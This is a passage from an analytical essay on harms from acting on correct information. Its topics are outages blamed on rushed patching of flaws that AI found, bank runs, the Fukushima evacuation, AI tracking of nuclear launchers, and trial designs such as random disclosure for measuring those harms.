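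Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in how its email service had configured Windows. Without the defect, the servers would have coped with three ordinary events that coincided: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, traffic moved onto them from the Teams chat service, and peak North American demand. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, who date the outage to 11 November, report that Microsoft had traced it to a network fix that it began installing over the summer. Microsoft did not say what the fix was for, so it may have been connected with security work, but there is no evidence that it was. The company also said that the outage did not come from "AI / agents", though that may only mean that no AI system was in control.

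The FAA's failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, report that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, initially pointed to a contractor, L3Harris, that was updating old technology at a remote site. L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router, which flooded the network with messages after engineers converted a circuit from copper to optical fibre. Ryan (2026), in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, reports that the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise disputes this, saying the device was not a router and worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on. Neither company mentions a security patch.

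The evidence about the banks is second-hand. Three people familiar with private talks told *The Washington Sun* that Wall Street executives had said that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages". Warner's office may have learned this from the same talks, so the two accounts may not be independent.

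JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug, which is compatible with a bad patch, but neither Stanciuc nor Forlini identifies the patch or the flaw it was meant to fix. Executives who had to explain themselves to Congress also had a reason to prefer the patch explanation, because a rush to block hackers sounds better than an ordinary mistake. A bad patch is a plausible cause, especially given how much patching the banks were doing, but the public evidence for it is weak.

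The NSA case is much stronger. NSANet, the internal network that NSA staff use for classified messages, failed during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. In *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), a source familiar with the outage says Clayton was right. Less than a month earlier, the NSA (2026) had recommended the PHP patches to others.

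The disruption lasted three days. Managers staggered employees' arrival times because logging in put the most strain on the network, and at one point the NSA closed its headquarters to most staff. In *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, Matishak (2026) cites sources who said that intelligence work at the agency's Georgia site had not suffered. If that is true of the whole agency, the main harm was a few days of lost work and inconvenience.

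Clayton told a congressional committee that the outages were separate failures associated with maintenance and technical changes, and that none was part of a coordinated attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Clayton also told the committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing. The two statements are consistent, because more frequent patching and upgrading could make outages more likely even if each outage is a separate failure. Still, one bad week is too little evidence to show that outages have become more common.

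### Did AI find the flaws that the NSA was patching?

The day after the NSA's network failed, Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability. Clayton's mention of the October alert suggests that the two PHP flaws were involved. If so, AI was only partly responsible for their discovery. A human developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, and researchers using AI showed in 2026 how dangerous it was. Accounts of the other flaw's discovery conflict. AP attributes both discoveries to AI, while EconoTimes reports that OpenAI credited Calif's use of its model with only one.

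The net effect depends less on who noticed the flaw first than on what would have happened without AI. PHP's developers had known about the first problem for two years without fixing it, and the reports in August made a fix urgent. Without those reports, the NSA would probably not have been installing the patch in November.

The patch itself may not have been faulty. Clayton's description suggests that some machines failed to start properly afterwards, which can happen after any maintenance, particularly on old equipment. The public does not know whether the NSA tested the patch on similar machines first.

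### How many of the flaws would attackers have used?

Finding a flaw that no attacker would ever have used is like finding a harmless cancer. Patching it has the same risks as patching any other flaw but prevents no attacks. The closest software equivalent to an estimate of overdiagnosis is the share of known flaws that attackers have used.

Garrity's figures come from VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploitation. Of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had attributed to AI-assisted discovery, VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, so attackers seem about as likely to exploit the flaws that AI finds as any others. Only one of the 126 published Glasswing flaws was confirmed as exploited. Garrity concludes that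 the available evidence does not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery.

The other 1,047 flaws may not have been harmless, since many had been public for only a short time. Among the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median time between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, but a flaw published in June had at most a month before the half-year ended. Garrity accepts that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later. The count also came too early to include the PHP flaws of October.

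A flaw may also go unused because people patched it, and that doesn't show it was harmless. Exploitation rates already reflect the patching that many organisations did.

Some attacks also never become public. A spy agency that breaks into a network, for example, has good reason to keep its method secret. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools that help customers decide which flaws to patch first. Such tools are worth more if most flaws can wait. This doesn't suggest that the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the company's interpretation of them.

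VulnCheck does have one source of evidence that avoids the problem of patching. It runs "canaries", real computers that it leaves vulnerable so that it can watch for attacks on known flaws that nobody has fixed. Attackers used four of the 14 AI-attributed flaws against the canaries, and 61 of all 495 flaws that joined VulnCheck's list in those six months. That low overall share shows the limits of the method, since an attacker with one target in mind will never touch a canary, and no company can run a copy of every vulnerable product.

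The comparison with medicine also fails in an important respect, because announcing a software flaw can make it more dangerous, whereas reporting a tumour does not make it more aggressive. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers use language models to reverse-engineer patches and attack systems that have not yet installed them. A flaw that was harmless while nobody knew about it may therefore become a serious threat on the day its patch appears. Watching and waiting, which worked well for small thyroid cancers, is riskier for a company whose attackers have read the announcement.

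Attackers can also swap one flaw for another. If a system has ten flaws that would each let an attacker in, fixing one achieves little while the other nine remain. Whether a particular flaw would have done harm therefore depends partly on which others people have already fixed.

### What eight times as many patches does to the risk

An invented example shows how the number of patches affects the risk of an outage. Suppose that each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage, and that the patches fail independently of one another. Then

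chance of at least one outage = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of patches. With 170 patches the chance is about 16%, and with 1,400 it is about 75%. The average patch is just as safe in both cases.

To bring the chance of an outage back down to 16%, the organisation would have to cut the risk per patch to about 0.012%, roughly an eighth of what it was. But with the same staff, it would have only an eighth of the time to test each patch. If rushed testing doubled the risk per patch to 0.2%, the chance of an outage would rise to 94%.

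Real patches are not independent. Microsoft's arrive in bundles, which customers can test together, and few customers run every product that the 1,400 fixes cover. If failures tend to cluster, the chance of at least one is lower, but several may occur in the same month. The 0.1% is also only an assumption. The example still shows that organisations can have more outages even if their patches and testing are no worse than before.

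An organisation could reduce outages by installing fewer patches but, as with the doctors who treated only 30 patients, this works only if someone can tell which cases matter. Installing 170 of the 1,400 patches would return the chance of an outage to 16%. If the organisation chose those 170 at random, and attackers use 1.3% of flaws, it would leave about 16 exploited flaws open.

Whether to install a particular patch depends on how bad an attack would be compared with an outage. If attackers use 1.3% of flaws, and each of those leads to attacks on 1% of vulnerable organisations, then one unpatched flaw has a 0.013% chance of leading to an attack on a given vulnerable organisation, compared with a 0.1% chance that the patch causes an outage. Patching then does more good than harm only if an attack would be more than about eight times as bad as an outage. For a bank, the theft of customer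 records could easily be that much worse than a morning of delayed payments. A hospital might be less sure, since an outage there could delay treatment.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance of an attack rises to 1%, and patching is worthwhile unless an outage would be more than ten times as bad as the attack. According to Garrity, a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise recommends patching by risk, in as little as three days in the most urgent cases. The factors include evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and whether the system is exposed to the public internet. Like the size thresholds for lung nodules, such rules let people leave some findings until later without having to defend each decision.

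Under a rule of this kind, the NSA would still have had to patch PHP, which attackers were already exploiting. But its staff might have been freed from less urgent work, leaving them more time to test that patch.

### Was the disruption worth it?

Some people in the industry think that institutions can't keep up with the flaws AI finds. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". An AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without showing what else a fix will break, and the person who approves the patch may not know either. Jeff Collins, the chief executive of the technology company WanAware, made a similar point, that machines now find flaws faster than people can test the patches. If they are right, organisations should release and install patches more slowly, or spend far more on testing.

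Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, but he regards this as a phase that organisations have to go through. He compares the situation to a cracked bridge, which causes disruption if engineers close it and a disaster if it collapses. He hopes that the number of flaws will peak and then fall as developers repair the underlying problems.

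That hope depends on developers removing flaws faster than they add them, and on the old ones running out. There was little sign of this in November. PHP needed seven more critical patches. On the day that the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organisations to patch a flaw that Calif had found with AI in the programming language Java. Fixing flaws may also remain slower than finding them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the AP reporters that AI is worse at creating patches than at exploiting bugs. At PHP, AI tools help to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

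PHP's experience also suggests that the volume of accurate information is only part of the problem. Between July and mid-October, its security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, impossible to reproduce or duplicates. The invalid reports were errors, so the work they caused did not result from accurate information. A duplicate can be correct, but it still takes time to handle and adds little once the team knows about the flaw.

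The history of the PHP flaws gives both sides some support. The developers' cautious approach since 2024 left most of the world's websites open to attack for two years, but when they finally hurried, one fix was incomplete. The NSA's outage is a poor example of haste because it happened during scheduled maintenance, 27 days after the patches came out, though that may be quick for a large classified network.

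To find out whether testing has suffered, researchers would need to know how many patches organisations installed and how many failed, before and after the rise in AI-found flaws. If the failure rate per patch has stayed the same, the extra outages come from more patching. If it has risen, Shah and Collins have a stronger case. Records of which patch was involved in each outage, who found the flaw, and what tests staff had run would also help.

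Those figures would still not show whether slower patching would have been better. To find out, researchers could count outages and break-ins at organisations that installed the PHP patches within days and at similar ones that took weeks. But well-run organisations might have fewer of both whatever their speed, so a fairer test would be for a large company to update its computers in a random order. Researchers could then see how many more attacks reached the computers updated later, and whether those updates went more smoothly.

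The public hears about the patches that fail spectacularly and almost nothing about the thousands that install without trouble. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the administration would ask companies to warn customers before big upgrades. That could help people prepare, but it would not show how many patches succeed and how many fail.

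## Could acting on accurate outputs cause a catastrophe?

There does not seem to be a documented case of an accurate AI output leading to a catastrophe, meaning harm on a national or global scale that happens before anyone can stop it. The needless thyroid operations in South Korea injured tens of thousands of people, but they took place over years, and doctors did fewer of them once the problem became well known. However, accurate warnings from sources other than AI have helped to ruin banks and set off deadly evacuations, and some researchers fear that better tracking of nuclear weapons could help start a war.

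Four conditions make it more likely that a harmful response will grow into a catastrophe:

- Many people or institutions act on the same information at once.
- They act too fast for anyone to notice a mistake and stop.
- Nobody can undo what they have done.
- There is little spare capacity, such as cash, hospital beds or time, to absorb the damage.

Removing a healthy thyroid meets the third condition. But surgeons operate on one patient at a time, so they have a chance to learn from the early cases.

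### How a correct warning can ruin a bank

A bank lends or invests most of its customers' deposits, so it cannot repay everyone on the same day. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a run on a healthy bank can be rational, because if enough other people are withdrawing their money, anyone who waits may get nothing.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, and it holds bonds that will pay $90 million when they mature. Interest rates have risen, so the bonds would sell for only $72 million today. An analyst correctly reports that the bank's assets are worth $92 million at current prices, $8 million less than it owes.

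If the depositors do nothing, the bank will eventually collect $110 million and repay them all (ignoring interest and running costs). If they withdraw more than the $20 million in cash, it has to sell bonds at a loss:

| Withdrawn | Bonds sold (value at maturity) | Bonds left | Still owed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $0 | $90m | $80m | Bank survives |
| $60m | $50m | $40m | $40m | Bank just survives |
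| $80m | $75m | $15m | $20m | $5m short |
| $92m | $90m | $0 | $8m | $8m short |

The bank fails if depositors withdraw more than $60 million. A depositor who expects others to react to the analyst's report has good reason to withdraw too. The report was true before anyone acted on it, so it is not simply a self-fulfilling prediction.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in a similar way in March 2023. It announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise money. According to the Federal Reserve's review, customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, but regulators closed the bank first. Many of its customers were technology companies that knew one another or had the same investors, and more than 90% of the deposits were above the limit for government insurance.

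It is unclear how much of the harm came from the announcement. The bank's losses were real, and it might have failed later anyway, perhaps at greater cost. An earlier warning could have pushed its managers to fix the problem. The government guaranteed all deposits within days, so customers did not lose their money. Deposit insurance works partly by removing the reason to run, so people can learn about a bank's problems without making them worse.

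There is no sign that AI caused this run. Regulators are more concerned that many financial firms will rely on similar AI models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned in 2024 that this could make markets move together more. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using a small number of models might build up the same positions and react the same way to a shock.

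Acting on accurate outputs could cause a catastrophe if many firms did so at once. If every firm's model correctly detects that a bond has become riskier and every firm sells, the price may fall much further than the extra risk justifies, and firms that borrowed to buy the bond may go bankrupt. Something like this happened with much simpler software on 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. A presidential task force found that "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, had added heavily to the selling. The programs correctly detected that prices had fallen, and selling might have protected one fund, but too many funds were following the same rule.

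### The deaths from the Fukushima evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, and more than 150,000 people eventually left their homes. The warning behind the order was correct, since the reactors released dangerous amounts of radiation.

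Japanese authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of moving. This total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths. In 2021 the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported that it had found no direct harm to residents' health from radiation. Japan has paid compensation for one plant worker's death from lung cancer.

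These figures alone do not show that the evacuation was a mistake, because it may be why radiation harmed so few people. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University estimated that the accident would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They also estimated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 radiation deaths. By then about 600 deaths had been attributed to the evacuation, so it may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

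The case against a rushed evacuation is clearest for frail, elderly people. Michio Murakami and colleagues (2015) studied three nursing homes and estimated how many days of life the residents and staff would lose in total under different policies:

| Policy | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation (what happened) | 11,000 |
| Stay, with a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts each | 5,800 |
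| Stay, with a dose of 20 millisieverts each | 1,100 |
| Evacuate carefully three months later | 27 |

A dose of 100 millisieverts raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by roughly half a percentage point. For an 85-year-old, that is a much smaller danger than a long bus journey without a nurse. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant died during the evacuation or soon after it, many of them probably from cold, dehydration or lack of treatment. There were too few suitable vehicles and too few places ready to receive the patients. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) compared five nursing homes and found that death rates rose sharply after the evacuation at some but not at others, which suggests that how staff carried it out mattered a great deal.

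Defenders of the evacuation have two good replies. First, the table's figures for the alternatives count only radiation, but patients who stayed would have faced other dangers because some staff had fled and delivery drivers were refusing to enter the area. Second, officials had to decide before they knew how much radiation would escape. Most of it blew out over the Pacific, partly by luck. Two weeks into the crisis, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission was still preparing a worst-case scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave.

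Withholding accurate information did harm too. A government computer system called SPEEDI had forecast where the radiation would spread, but officials did not publish the forecasts promptly. Some people from the town of Namie spent several days in the path of the fallout.

### How tracking nuclear missiles could start a war

A state with nuclear weapons deters an attack mainly by being able to retaliate after one. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The state can protect its missiles by putting them in hardened underground silos or hiding them on submarines or trucks.

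Silos no longer offer much protection. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of research by political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If an attacker fired two of these warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 but only about 2 would survive today.

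Mobile missiles and submarines are hard to destroy because the enemy does not know where they are. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND paper based on three workshops with experts, explains how AI could find the launchers by combining satellite images and other data. A country with this ability might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis. Its rival, fearing that, might fire first.

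Suppose a country's leaders think a war they start would do their country 90 points of damage, and a war their rival starts would do 95. Striking first makes sense only if they think there is more than about a 95% chance that the rival is about to attack (90/95). The rival then learns to track their launchers and could now destroy them all by attacking first, which the leaders rate at 180 points of damage. The threshold falls to 50% (90/180). The rival can work this out too, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike before one comes.

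Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour in response to the information. Even if the tracking is perfectly accurate and the country doing it has no plan to attack, its rival cannot be sure that it won't.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. Geist and Lohn calculate that a mobile launcher may drive away before a warhead arrives, even if the attacker knows where it is. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker would need three very large warheads, or five smaller ones, to be confident of destroying one launcher, but one or two would be enough if the missiles were fired from nearby. An attacker would therefore want to move its forces close to the launchers, which would alarm the other side. Its chance to strike might also last only minutes. Agreements to keep such weapons at a distance could reduce the danger.

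The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. One panellist argued that slowness helps in a nuclear crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. A country that fears losing its weapons has less time to spare, and may, for example, plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. Geist and Lohn think Russia has moved in this direction because it fears the United States could find its mobile missiles.

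A rival may act on the belief that the tracking works, even if it doesn't. Pimpale (2026) similarly argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that countries that fall behind in AI might build more weapons and allow less time for decisions years before anyone could disarm them. There are also fewer agreements to limit such a race. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

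### Why better sensing might not undermine deterrence

An attacker has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each mobile launcher, it has a 36% chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a force of 20, and a 0.6% chance of destroying all 100 in a force of 100. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. Countries with few launchers, such as North Korea, therefore probably have more to fear from tracking than Russia or China.

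Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be disastrous for a country trying to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Lalwani doubted that a president would rely on an AI system's conclusion that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

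Hiding missiles can also be cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention decoy trucks and netting over roads, neither of which requires advanced AI. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modelled how several kinds of sensor could work together and concluded that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles safe today.

Submarines are harder still to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects them to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Seawater is noisy, and quiet submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. New sensors are also easier to install and maintain near home, where China and Russia keep their missile submarines, so the sensors should help defenders more than attackers. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and found that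 only one, the use of AI to analyse underwater sound, would improve detection. He expects gradual gains and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, had objected that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

Pimpale disagrees, arguing that large fleets of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, that underwater drones could then follow them, and that the main obstacle has been cost. He thinks military equipment could cost a tenth as much by the mid-2030s if AI did most of the design and engineering. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites and missile defences faster than its rivals could respond.

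Part of this disagreement is about how fast AI will change engineering, which studies of known sensors cannot settle. But cheaper satellites would not make seawater easier to see through, and Pimpale's plan needs several huge projects to all succeed. For now, the evidence favors the view that large nuclear powers can keep some of their weapons hidden. This is only partly reassuring, because a frightened government might not believe it.

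Better sensing could also prevent a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make such false alarms less likely. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing systems are partly automated and AI could improve how they process and verify information. Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, argues in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's systems.

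The benefit depends on who has the information and what it is about. A reliable report that no missiles are coming gives leaders a reason to wait, but knowing where the enemy's missiles are gives them a reason to hurry. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that many of the same technologies could provide both kinds of information. Geist and Lohn add that better intelligence would calm rivals only if they all had similar access to it, and that a government confident of predicting its enemy's reactions might take more risks.

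### Which of these dangers involve AI today

| Case | Accurate information | Role of AI | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | The bank had lost money on its bonds | None known | Yes, in 2023 |
| Fukushima evacuation | The reactors were releasing radiation | None known | Yes, but the net effect is disputed |
| Financial firms using similar models | An investment has become riskier | Firms already use AI | No known AI-driven crisis |
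| Tracking nuclear weapons | Where the launchers or submarines are | Research and some military use | No |

The military work is mostly secret. The Japan Times (2018) carried a Reuters report that the United States had several classified programmes to develop AI that could anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. According to The New Republic, AI is increasingly part of the systems behind "left of launch", a doctrine of stopping missiles before they take off. None of this shows that any country can find all of a major rival's weapons.

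The closest thing to a large-scale case may be the rush to take websites offline because of the PHP flaws in October 2026. Many organisations acted quickly on the same correct warning, but they could switch their sites back on. Most of the outages that November have a much weaker link to AI.

The lack of a known catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Armed forces and banks rarely reveal which outputs they acted on. Investigators may also overlook an AI system's part in a disaster if they check only whether its output was correct.

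## Measuring the harm once a system is in use

A hospital or public agency that uses an AI system can measure whether acting on the system's correct outputs does harm. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC can't show this, because they don't measure what people do with the outputs.

One way to measure this harm is to give each kind of output a value that reflects its consequences. A more direct way is to hide the output from some staff at random and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose staff saw it.

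### Giving findings a value

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin took the first approach in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They scored a test or model by its net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of people tested and pₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment or a biopsy. The threshold reflects how someone weighs missing a disease against treating or biopsying someone unnecessarily. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10% and accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. Each needless biopsy therefore counts one-ninth as much as finding a cancer.

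Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give the example of 100 men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, of whom 25 have a high-grade tumour. At a risk threshold of 10%, a needless biopsy counts a ninth as much as finding a high-grade tumour, so the net benefit of a biopsy for everyone is 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%. Using a second marker to decide who has a biopsy would mean only 72 biopsies and would find 22 of the 25 tumours, for a slightly lower net benefit of 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%. At a threshold of 20%, a needless biopsy counts a quarter as much as finding a tumour, and using the second marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5% compared with 6.3%. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can see where the ranking changes (here, at about 11%).

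The formula counts every true positive as a gain. If the condition is "cancer", finding a harmless cancer adds as much to the score as finding one that would have killed the patient. Vickers and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only high-grade tumours as true positives, so finding a low-grade tumour counts as a needless biopsy. But a man who learns he has a low-grade tumour may have surgery, which is much worse than a biopsy.

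The following adaptation, which is not part of the published method, gives harmless findings a weight of their own:

adapted net benefit = C/n − h × H/n − f × F/n

C is the number of consequential true positives, H is the number of harmless ones, and F is the number of false positives. The weight f is pₜ / (1 − pₜ), as before. The weight h is the harm of acting on a harmless finding, as a fraction of the benefit of acting on a consequential one. Setting h to −1 gives the original formula, in which acting on a harmless finding is as beneficial as acting on a consequential one.

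Suppose two detectors each screen 1,000 people. The threshold is 5%, so f is 1/19. Suppose also that treating a harmless cancer does half as much harm as treating a dangerous one does good.

| | Consequential | Harmless | False positives | Original net benefit per 1,000 | Adapted net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector | 8 | 2 | 38 | 8 | 5 |
| Newer detector | 9 | 11 | 38 | 18 | 1.5 |

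The newer detector looks more than twice as good under the original formula but less than a third as good under the adapted one. It finds one additional dangerous cancer and nine additional harmless ones, so it is better only if h is less than one-ninth.

The weakness of the adapted formula is that nobody can count C and H directly. An analyst would have to take an estimate of overdiagnosis from a screening trial, and for breast cancer those estimates vary widely. It would be sensible to calculate the result for several of these estimates, just as a decision curve shows results for a range of thresholds.

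Both formulas also assume that people follow the threshold. Vickers and colleagues note that an anxious doctor might order a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. They suggest adding studies of what doctors actually do and what happens to patients.

### Hiding outputs at random

In *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021) describe a design called random disclosure, in which everyone has the test but chance decides whose result the doctors see. With an AI detector it would work like this:

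1. The system examines everyone and stores its outputs.
2. A computer randomly decides, for each person, whether staff see the output.
3. Researchers check the outputs in both groups against the same reference standard, without knowing who was in which group.
4. They compare the outcomes of people whose output was correct.

For the people whose output stays hidden, the system is running silently. The two sets of people with correct outputs differ only by chance and in whether staff saw the output, so

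effect of acting on correct outputs = average outcome when shown − average outcome when hidden

Strictly, this is the effect of showing a correct output rather than of acting on it, since staff will sometimes see one and do nothing. If people do worse when staff see the correct output than when staff don't, the accurate information has done net harm.

The comparison works for detection because each patient either has a nodule or doesn't before the computer assigns them to a group. But the check in step 3 must be equally thorough in both groups. If only patients with a visible output have biopsies, researchers will confirm cancers in that group and miss the same kind of cancer in the other. They can avoid this by using material from before the assignment, for example by having a panel of radiologists reread the original scan. The panel can determine whether there is a nodule, but often can't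 tell whether it is cancer. When it can't, researchers can compare everyone the system flagged, though the result will mix the effects of correct findings and errors.

Trials can withhold results from doctors even when the test is invasive. In *1-Year Outcomes of Angina Management Guided by Invasive Coronary Function Testing (CorMicA)*, every patient had the heart test, but cardiologists learned the results for only half of them. Doctors may object to hiding a finding that could be cancer, but a trial can delay the analysis so that nobody knows those results until the trial ends. *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials* (Sasieni and Brentnall, 2024) discusses trials that take blood from everyone, test one group's samples immediately and store the rest until the end. A hospital could do the same with scans, as long as it later ran the same version of the software on the stored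 ones.

The researchers would still have to decide whether to tell people about a late positive result, which could cause anxiety and confusion. Participants may disagree about this, as people interviewed for *Acceptability of at-home urine self-testing for bladder health problems* had a wide range of views on researchers concealing some of their results.

### Why forecasts need a different comparison

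Showing people a forecast can change whether it comes true. Suppose software predicts that 1,000 patients will die within 90 days, and doctors see the forecast for a random 500 of them. The warning leads to better care, and 140 of those patients die, compared with 200 of the 500 whose forecasts were hidden.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Death rate where the forecast came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
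| Forecast hidden | 500 | 200 | 40% | 100% |
| Forecast shown | 500 | 140 | 28% | 100% |

The warnings saved 60 lives, but a researcher who looked only at correct forecasts would conclude that they made no difference, because every patient whose forecast was correct died, with or without a warning. Comparing another outcome, such as days in hospital, would also be misleading, because the 140 patients who died despite the warning were probably sicker than the 200 who died without it.

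Evaluators can compare people whose forecasts were shown with people who had the same forecast but whose forecasts were hidden, whether or not the forecasts came true. This measures the effect of showing the forecast, but it cannot isolate the effect of showing correct forecasts. The hidden forecasts are still useful for judging accuracy, because nobody acted on them.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a real trial of this kind, with 15,965 hospital patients. Software analyzed their heart tracings and, in one group, warned doctors when it predicted a high risk of death. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, 3.6% of patients in that group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Most of the difference was among patients the software had rated high-risk,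 who died at a 31% lower rate if their doctors were warned (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). The warnings seem to have made the predicted deaths less likely.

### The kidney-alert trial

A large trial of hospital alerts shows how displaying alerts at random can help detect harm, although these alerts came from a simple rule, not AI. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied alerts for a sudden loss of kidney function that affects about 15% of hospital patients. The condition causes no symptoms, and fewer than half of cases appear in the patient's record.

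The software checked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. It flagged an increase of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or a level 1.5 times the lowest of the previous week. These are the standard criteria for acute kidney injury, so the alerts were almost always correct by definition. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 never had the condition, and all 11 met the criteria because of laboratory errors.

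The trial ran in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island from March 2018 to December 2019. When someone opened an eligible patient's record, the software randomly assigned the patient to visible or silent alerts. A visible alert popped up for anyone authorized to order treatment. It linked to a list of low-risk tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. The software logged silent alerts without displaying them.

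Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those with silent ones had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alerts changed care slightly. For example, doctors ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4% of patients in the visible group and 34.8% in the silent group.

Deaths alone followed a more worrying pattern:

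| Hospitals | Patients | Died, visible alerts | Died, silent alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | About 1 |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the visible group and 33 in the silent group. The silent group's death rate of 8.6% does not seem to have been unusually low, because such patients died at the same rate at these hospitals two years before the trial. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk, but it was still 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31).

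This is still a subgroup result, and Wilson and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. They had planned to compare the hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, so a large gap in one of those divisions is less surprising than its p-value of 0.003 suggests.

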